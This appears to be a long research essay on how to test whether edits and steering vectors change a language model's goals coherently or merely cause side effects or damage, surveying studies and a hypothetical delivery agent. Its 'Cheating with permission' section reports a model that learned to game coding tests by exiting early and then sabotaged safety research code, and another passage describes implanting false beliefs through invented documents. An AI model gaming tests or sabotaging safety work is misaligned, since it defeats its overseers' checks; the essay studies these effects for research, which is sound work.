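Edits to facts can have equally strange effects, and here it is easier to say which changes would be rational, because we can ask what follows from the new fact. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten factual edits to the weights of Llama3-8B, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. They gave the original and edited models the same prompts. One language model read a sample of the replies and described how the two models differed. Another used the description to guess which model had written each new reply. The researchers kept only the descriptions that improved these guesses.

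The edited model often drifted from the question to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When asked about entertainers, it routinely described them as political figures. It also tended to turn conversations into questionnaires, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that used only yes-or-no answers to statements about the model's character found almost no change. Some of the differences in longer replies were subtle. On average, comparing the judge's scores for one reply from each model would correctly identify which was which about 63 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

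The drift could have come from the edits through a chain of associations, since Tirana is in Albania and texts about Albania often discuss communism. But nothing about Tirana implies that a singer is a politician. Pope and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires came from the question-and-answer format of the edits, much as a vector made from texts about curt drivers could make the delivery agent curt. When they tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, they found no reliable differences on the prompts about character.

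The side effects sometimes depend on how researchers calculate a steering vector. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods on three models, using 18 sets of test questions. Two of the methods each reduced the number of unsupported claims that Llama-3.1-8B made and improved its accuracy by roughly 50 per cent. One also made the model less likely to contradict a text it had been given, while the other made it more likely to.

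As with the delivery agent's three vectors, an effect that varies from one vector to another probably doesn't come from a shared goal, such as caring more about accuracy. The two methods may also have given Llama different goals that both happened to reduce unsupported claims.

The side effects varied between models too. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the texts they had been given, Gemma-2-2B became more likely to agree with left-wing opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-wing ones. Across the models, steering against false or unsupported claims shifted political answers by up to 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right. A holist could explain this by saying that the models began with different beliefs, so the same goal led them to different conclusions. To support that explanation, she would need to identify a belief that connects being faithful to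 a document with being left-wing, and show that Gemma had it before the edit. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the steering changed the models' reasoning scores by less than 2 per cent on average.

Side effects can even fade with distance, like heat from a radiator. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured this for unlearning, in which researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. The subject here was biology that could help someone to make weapons. Starting from 584 topics, they used Wikipedia to find related articles at increasing distances and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. They then averaged the loss of accuracy at each distance:

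loss at distance x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after), over topics at distance x

All eight methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target, and with most of them the loss shrank as topics became less related to it. With ELM, a method for erasing concepts, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, whereas two others, TAR and GradDiff, caused large losses at every distance. ELM produced nearly the same pattern in three other model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

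A person who forgot how anthrax makes people ill would have no reason to forget a little about flu as well, so a smooth curve like this need not be a sensible response to losing some knowledge. Whether one change gives a reason for another doesn't depend on how similar their topics are. The delivery agent's goal of arriving today gives it a reason to change when it charges its battery, a very different subject, but no reason to forget tomorrow's timetable, a closely related one. The distances in the experiment also depend partly on wording. For example, the articles closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, included an album of the same name and, slightly further away, the blood orange.

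Accuracy fell most on the original test questions about the subject. The models did much better on new questions about the same topics, which led Rinberg and colleagues to suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. The makers of the delivery agent would risk missing a similar problem if they relied on their direct test.

These results are all structured side effects. If the delivery agent's makers found a clear pattern in its side effects, they could rule out random disturbance, but they would still have to show that the pattern resulted from what the agent wanted and believed.

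### Cheating with permission

A result from training is more encouraging for holists. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model at the AI company Anthropic on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making a program stop early so that it appeared to pass its tests. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other situations, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research.

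The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, and did so more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers had rewarded the same behaviour both times and changed only what they told the model about whether it was acceptable.

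A holist can explain this by saying that what a person learns from an action depends on how she understands it. Bluffing at poker doesn't usually make someone a liar at home, because bluffing is part of the game, but someone who cheats may well come to think of herself as a person who breaks rules. If training had given the model only an isolated habit of writing certain programs, it would be surprising if a sentence about permission changed its behaviour elsewhere so much.

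But the wider misbehaviour was not the kind of coherent change that a rational-causal holist needs. Sabotaging safety research doesn't help a model pass programming tests, so wanting to pass them gives it no reason for sabotage. The model may instead have learned an association, since people who cheat in stories and news reports often do other bad things too. But an interpretationist could say that the training gave the model a dishonest character that includes both cheating and sabotage.

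Other explanations don't involve the model's understanding of its reasons. When the instructions already permit cheating, the model may need a smaller change to its weights before it cheats reliably, and a smaller change may have fewer effects elsewhere. Or the training may tie the cheating to the instruction that permits it, so that the model behaves differently when that instruction is absent. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare two instructions that make the model equally likely to cheat at the start of training, only one of which permits cheating. If permission still limited the spread, the holist's explanation would be much more plausible.

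## How to tell coherent change from damage

Edits to neural networks often cause side effects that are orderly but aren't obviously connected to any goal. The makers of an edited agent can calculate exactly what a rational agent with the new goal would do only in very simple settings. In other settings, they have to rely on tests that should give different results depending on whether the edit caused coherent change, orderly side effects or damage.

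### The missing standard

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with editing the beliefs of language models, three of which also apply to goals.

What follows from an edit depends on background beliefs that the editor may not know. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black. She has inspected every object in the world but one, and every raven she saw was black. If the last object is a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If she had a billion objects left, the apple would be almost no evidence. Two people with different background beliefs can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple, and two agents with the same new goal may rationally act differently. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier research on model editing that took a model's background beliefs into account,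 although Dong and colleagues have since done so.

Many outcomes may be equally reasonable after an edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. A goal edit can leave the same kind of choice open, so a test that accepts only one outcome will count sensible behaviour as a failure.

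Finally, a language model may have no single set of attitudes, because it learned from text by many authors and may imitate different people in different contexts. An edit may change only some of these imitations. A delivery agent, for example, might hurry when it writes as a driver but not when it writes as a dispatcher. Later training for truthful, consistent answers may give a model beliefs of its own, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows to what extent it does. An edit may therefore fail to spread because the editing method is flawed, because the model is bad at staying consistent, or because it is imitating someone else.

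Their remedy was to build an artificial world simple enough for them to calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other items from the database Wikidata and decided which facts should make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They generated a text of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) about this world and used it to train a small language model. They also fitted a Bayesian model, an ideal reasoner that follows the laws of probability, to the same text. To work out someone's occupation, it considers every place where they might have studied:

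p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation given school) × p(school)

Suppose an edit makes it 95 per cent likely that a woman went to a music college, where 60 per cent of students become musicians, and 5 per cent likely that she went to a law school, where 2 per cent do. The probability that she is a musician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57 per cent.

The edited language model always gave the new answer to the question the researchers had edited, and its answers about other people were almost as accurate as before, so it would have passed a normal locality test. But when the edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model got that fact right only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, the researchers edited the model to say that a woman had attended a university whose graduates were mostly politicians, and the model failed to update her occupation. The model's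 probabilities for logically related sentences were incoherent even before the edit. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

More recent attempts at belief editing have worked better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model with 70 billion parameters 24 false beliefs, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each belief, they described a world in which it was true, to narrow down the possible outcomes. Training the model on 40,000 invented documents set in that world often worked. For example, the model used the belief when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and defended it against a second model over four rounds of debate. Precise edits to the weights worked poorly. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were fragile. For instance, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve problems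 but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The makers of the delivery agent could similarly train it on documents that describe a world in which it is punctual, including what it sacrifices to be on time. But if the documents mention the ring road, taking that road is no longer evidence that the agent worked out for itself how to be on time. The makers should leave some consequences of punctuality out of the documents and test the agent on those.

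They could also build an artificial world for goals. They would train an agent from scratch on thousands of deliveries, with instructions that state how much arriving today is worth each time, and give it all its information about roads and tolls. They could then edit the agent to raise that value from 2 to 10 without changing the instructions. For any delivery, Bradley's rule for changed values would give the new value of each option, and the makers could score the agent by how much value it loses:

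shortfall = value of the best option − value of the option it chose

If the fast road is worth 6 and the slow road 4, an agent on the slow road falls short by 2. Two equally good plans both have a shortfall of 0, so the score doesn't penalise an agent for choosing either. The makers could also compare the edited agent with an unedited copy whose instructions set the value at 10. A good score would show that such an edit is possible, but not that ordinary language models work the same way, because this agent's training makes it unusually useful to represent the goal separately.

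### Mistakes the agent already makes

An agent may behave incoherently before anyone edits it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

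If someone had edited this agent to reach the goal faster and then seen it collecting keys, they might have blamed the edit. The makers of the delivery agent should therefore run every test on an unedited copy too, and count only the differences between the two. They also need to know how often the unedited agent acts in line with its own estimates. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, they can't expect 95 per cent after the edit.

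Some apparent mistakes may be sensible given what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to read the agent's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so the classifiers probably missed some of the agent's information about the grid.

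### Predictions made in advance

In the first test, the makers compare the predictions they wrote down before the edit with the agent's behaviour in situations that nobody used to build or adjust the edit. If the change is coherent, the agent should switch only where the makers predicted. A structured side effect should follow some other pattern, such as how closely each situation resembles the texts used to make the vector. Damage should produce errors unrelated to the value of arriving today.

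The makers also need to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as no difference. Xu and Sun (2026) did this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, a study of moral reasoning. Before scoring replies to eight held-out dilemmas, they fixed their vectors, strengths and analysis, and chose one twelfth of the scale as the smallest useful effect. They concluded that an effect was too small only if the upper limit of their estimate fell below that figure. Without such a rule, makers who tested only a few trips could conclude that nothing had changed when they had too little evidence to tell.

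But accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a change is coherent. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) predicted how often steered models would give answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, their predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, yet their formula has only four fitted numbers and includes nothing about means and ends. The makers should therefore also write down a rival forecast, such as that the agent will do whatever the drivers in the training texts did, and concentrate on choices where the two forecasts disagree.

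### Changing a goal and a belief together

A coherent change depends on a belief, so it should disappear when the belief does. The makers can compare four versions of the agent: unedited, with the edited goal, with a changed belief, and with both. If the edit merely made "ring road" a more likely answer, or caused damage unconnected with roads, its effect should be the same whatever the agent believes about the road.

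Measuring changes in behaviour in percentage points can mislead. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, a gain of 38 points, but raises 2 per cent only to about 13. A crude push towards the ring road would therefore seem to weaken when the agent believed the road was slow, even if the push took no account of that belief.

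The makers can avoid this trap by finding a case in which the edit should reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the agent believes that the fast road is blocked, which leaves a 0.3 chance of arriving today, but that it is free. The slow road costs 1 and gives a 0.5 chance. When arriving today is worth 2, the options are worth

fast road: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6
slow road: 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

so the agent should take the fast road. When arriving today is worth 10, they are worth 3 and 4, so it should switch to the slow road. The edit that draws the agent to the fast road when it is clear should push it away when it is blocked. A fixed push towards one road can't do both.

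This shows why a steering vector for a goal should have different effects in different situations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats a vector as purer if it introduces the same concept whatever the instruction. That standard is sensible for a vector meant to add a topic, but a vector that made the agent mention the ring road in every reply would score well.

The test's main weakness is that telling an agent something may not change what it believes. Slocum and colleagues found that prompts could get a model to use a false fact, but that it often abandoned the fact when challenged. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and Gemini was hard to talk out of this. When the prompts were more theatrical, one line telling it to stop role-playing was nearly always enough to make it stop. The makers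 should therefore question the agent about the road again later, in a different context. They should also measure its other beliefs after the edit, because an edit that convinced the agent that every customer was desperate could pass this test too.

### Skill

Damage should make the agent worse at tasks it still has reason to do well. The makers can give both copies the same explicit task, such as finding the quickest route regardless of cost, along with unrelated tasks such as adding up parcels. If the edit changed only a goal, both copies should do equally well. If the edited copy does worse at everything, the edit has probably damaged it.

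Xu and Sun included a check of this kind. They would count a vector as useful only if it lowered the accuracy and coherence of replies by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised refusals by no more than two percentage points.

A structured side effect can leave every skill intact, so an agent that writes curt but accurate messages will pass a skills test. An agent may also do badly on the test because it doesn't care about the task or because it is rushing. Removing the deadline and stating plainly that accuracy matters should help with rushing, but it won't necessarily make an indifferent agent try.

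### Random edits and several strengths

Adding a random vector shows what an untargeted disturbance does. If random vectors of the same length also make the agent miscount parcels, the miscounting probably has nothing to do with punctuality. Random vectors should not reliably produce either a coherent change or a side effect of the training texts.

The makers need to check what random vectors do rather than assume they do nothing. Xu and Sun scored replies for Kantian reasoning, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarian reasoning, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Random vectors the same size as theirs lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Someone who measured only the balance between the two scores could have concluded that a random disturbance had made the model more Kantian.

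Vectors of equal length can have effects of different strengths. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that matching vectors by length removed much, but not all, of the difference between their effects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples didn't predict how well the vector worked across 50 behaviours. The makers should also match random vectors by how much the vectors disturb the agent's predictions on ordinary text.

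Testing several steering strengths provides more evidence. In the earlier example, the direct test should flip once arriving today is worth more than 3, and the choice of road should flip once it is worth more than 5. If stronger steering steadily raises this value, the direct test should therefore flip first. A structured side effect need not follow these thresholds, though it may by chance. Damage should appear mostly at high strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found that responses followed a smooth, S-shaped curve over a limited range of strengths, but this pattern broke down beyond that range.

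An average can also hide cases that steering moves in the wrong direction. Braun measures the share of these cases. When steering targets a goal, the makers should check whether the agent's beliefs gave it a reason to go the other way in those cases.

### Different edits with the same target

If several edits really give an agent the same goal, they should produce the same coherent changes in behaviour but different damage, since each edit disturbs different activations. The makers could compare three edits: a vector built from texts about impatient drivers, a vector built from texts about polite drivers with urgent parcels, and fine-tuning.

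Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. An earlier study had made the model more truthful by editing the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. The same simple edit was much less effective at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads stored truthfulness. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the random sets often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. At five of them, a single edit worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model.

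A successful edit at one place therefore gives the makers very little evidence about where the agent keeps its goal. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that such success doesn't show that the place was necessary, or the best one to edit. The result still helps with this test, because it shows that edits at different places can reach the same target. Wang and Veitch measured how truthful and informative the answers were and how far the model's predictions shifted overall, but not which other behaviours changed, so their experiment doesn't show whether the edits also shared side effects.

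Different edits can share a fault if they use the same method. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* studied how a model answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The days of the week roughly form a circle in the model's activations. A straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the circle, through activations the model doesn't normally have. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the model's answers along that line aren't always days of the week. When the researchers moved the activations around the circle instead, the most likely answer changed one day at a time from Monday to Friday. Across four tasks with days, months, letters and ages, this method kept the answers about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal range than straight lines did.

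Three straight-line vectors for punctuality might all push the agent's activations out of their normal range in a similar way and cause the same odd behaviour. The makers should include an edit that keeps the activations within that range. They could perhaps record the activations for parcels due in one hour, two hours and so on, and fit a curve through them. They would still have to show that the curve represents how much the agent cares about arriving on time, and not just how soon the parcel is due.

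Edits can also share a side effect because the instructions behind them overlap. Xu and Sun built one vector for Kantian reasoning and one for utilitarian reasoning, each by comparing a model's activations under an instruction to reason that way with its activations under a neutral instruction. Telling the model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. But the two vectors changed both scores in much the same way, and sometimes produced identical replies. Most of each vector represented something like a request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5 to 8 per cent of its squared length was specific to one of the two. Vectors built the same way for optimistic and pessimistic tones had different effects when applied strongly enough.

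Xu and Sun conclude that researchers should always compare a vector with one built for a competing target. The delivery agent's makers could build a vector for saving money in the same way they built the one for punctuality. If both vectors shorten the agent's messages, punctuality is probably not the reason, even if every punctuality vector shortens them.

### Blocking the route through planning

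A coherent change in the agent's route should depend on its planning. To test this, the makers can apply the edit to the whole network but restore the activations that carry the plan to their values in the unedited copy. If the agent writes its plan in words, they can instead have the unedited copy write the plan and the edited copy carry it out. The extra trips on the ring road should disappear if they came from planning, and remain if the edit acted directly on the choice of road. Damage to arithmetic should also remain, unless the agent does its sums while planning.

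The plan is hard to find. Arghal and colleagues could partly read their agent's next moves from its activations, but in early experiments, replacing activations at a single layer did not change its behaviour. They had to replace them at every layer, and at particular positions in the text. Xu and Sun recorded the activations that a framework's instruction produced at the last position of the prompt, then copied them at every layer into a model without that instruction. The model's next word matched the one produced with the instruction, but its full reply recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's effect on the balance between the frameworks. The rest of the effect must have come from other positions. If the makers block only one position, the plan may still change behaviour through another, and that change may look like a direct effect of the edit.

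Blocking may also disrupt planning itself, so the makers should first make the same kind of replacement between two unedited copies and check that nothing changes. Even a clean result wouldn't prove coherence, because a side effect can also pass through planning. For instance, an edit might make the agent write very short plans that leave out charging stops because they take more words.

### A second goal as a control

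Suppose the agent also wants fragile parcels to arrive intact. An edit for punctuality shouldn't change how it packs them when careful packing takes no extra time. When careful packing would make it late, it should accept more risk of breakage than before, by about as much as the new value it places on arriving today justifies. General damage would make it worse at protecting parcels in both cases. An edit that weakened its concern for parcels would make it careless even without time pressure.

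This is the same idea as putting a rat off one food and checking that it still works for another. Its weakness is that a side effect may not affect the second goal. For example, an agent that has become curt can still pack parcels perfectly. The makers should therefore choose at least two control goals, one closely connected with deliveries and one that isn't. They should also set up trade-offs between those two goals, such as whether to pay a toll to protect a parcel. An edit that changed only punctuality should not change how large a toll the agent will pay.

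### One edit from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an agent's makers build a steering vector for punctuality from texts about impatient drivers. They find that the unedited agent follows its own estimates in 90 per cent of its choices. They measure its beliefs, calculate which of 100 new choices should change if it valued arriving today more, and record their predictions that 50 will. The edited agent switches in 43 of those 50 and in 4 of the others. On 20 choices where predictions based on the goal differ from those based on the drivers' texts, the ones based on the goal are right 17 times.

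Next, they compare the agent's four collateral changes under different conditions. Each figure is a difference in percentage points from an unedited agent in the same situation.

| Hypothetical change | Steering vector | Reason removed | Random vectors | Vector from polite drivers | Plan from unedited copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips on the ring road | +40 | −6 | 0 | +38 | +2 |
| Skipped charging stops | +30 | +12 | +1 | +17 | +13 |
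| Very short messages | +35 | +34 | +2 | +3 | +33 |
| Miscounted loads | +4 | +4 | +4 | +5 | +4 |

To remove the agent's reason for each change, the makers tell it that the ring road is slow, let it charge while workers load the van, have it write only while the van is moving, and lift the deadline before it counts the parcels.

The trips on the ring road look coherent because they depend on the agent's belief about the road and on its plan, and a different vector produces almost as many. The skipped charging stops have two causes. About 12 of the 30 points remain when charging takes no time, and about as many remain when the unedited copy makes the plan, so the edit has probably also weakened the agent's habit of stopping. The short messages are a structured side effect, most likely of the impatient drivers' texts. The miscounted loads look like damage, because random vectors cause just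 as many.

The remaining tests support this reading. When the makers ask for the quickest route regardless of cost, both copies find it equally often, so the edit hasn't damaged route planning. As they increase the edit's strength, the result of the direct test changes before the choice of road does. A vector for saving money doesn't send the agent to the ring road. When it has time, the agent packs fragile parcels as carefully as before, and it will still pay the same toll to protect one.

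The makers also check that they haven't just changed a belief. The edited agent estimates how urgently customers need their parcels just as it did before, and it still chooses to deliver tonight when a customer says that tomorrow would suit her equally well. The makers can reasonably conclude that the edit made the agent care more about arriving today and also had other effects. Switching to the vector from polite drivers should get rid of the short messages, and lowering the strength might reduce the miscounting.

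The skill test and the random vectors mainly detect damage, so with only those two tests the makers would have found the miscounted loads but had no reason to doubt the short messages. Removing the agent's reason and blocking its planning separate structured side effects from coherent changes most directly. Advance predictions also do so when the makers test them against a rival forecast. Comparing different edits works only if the edits don't share texts or a fault in method. Testing a second goal reveals general damage, but it reveals a structured side effect only if the side effect affects that goal too. If the makers could run only one test for side effects, they should choose a case in which changing a belief ought to reverse the effect of the edit, because damage or a simple push towards one answer is unlikely to pass it.
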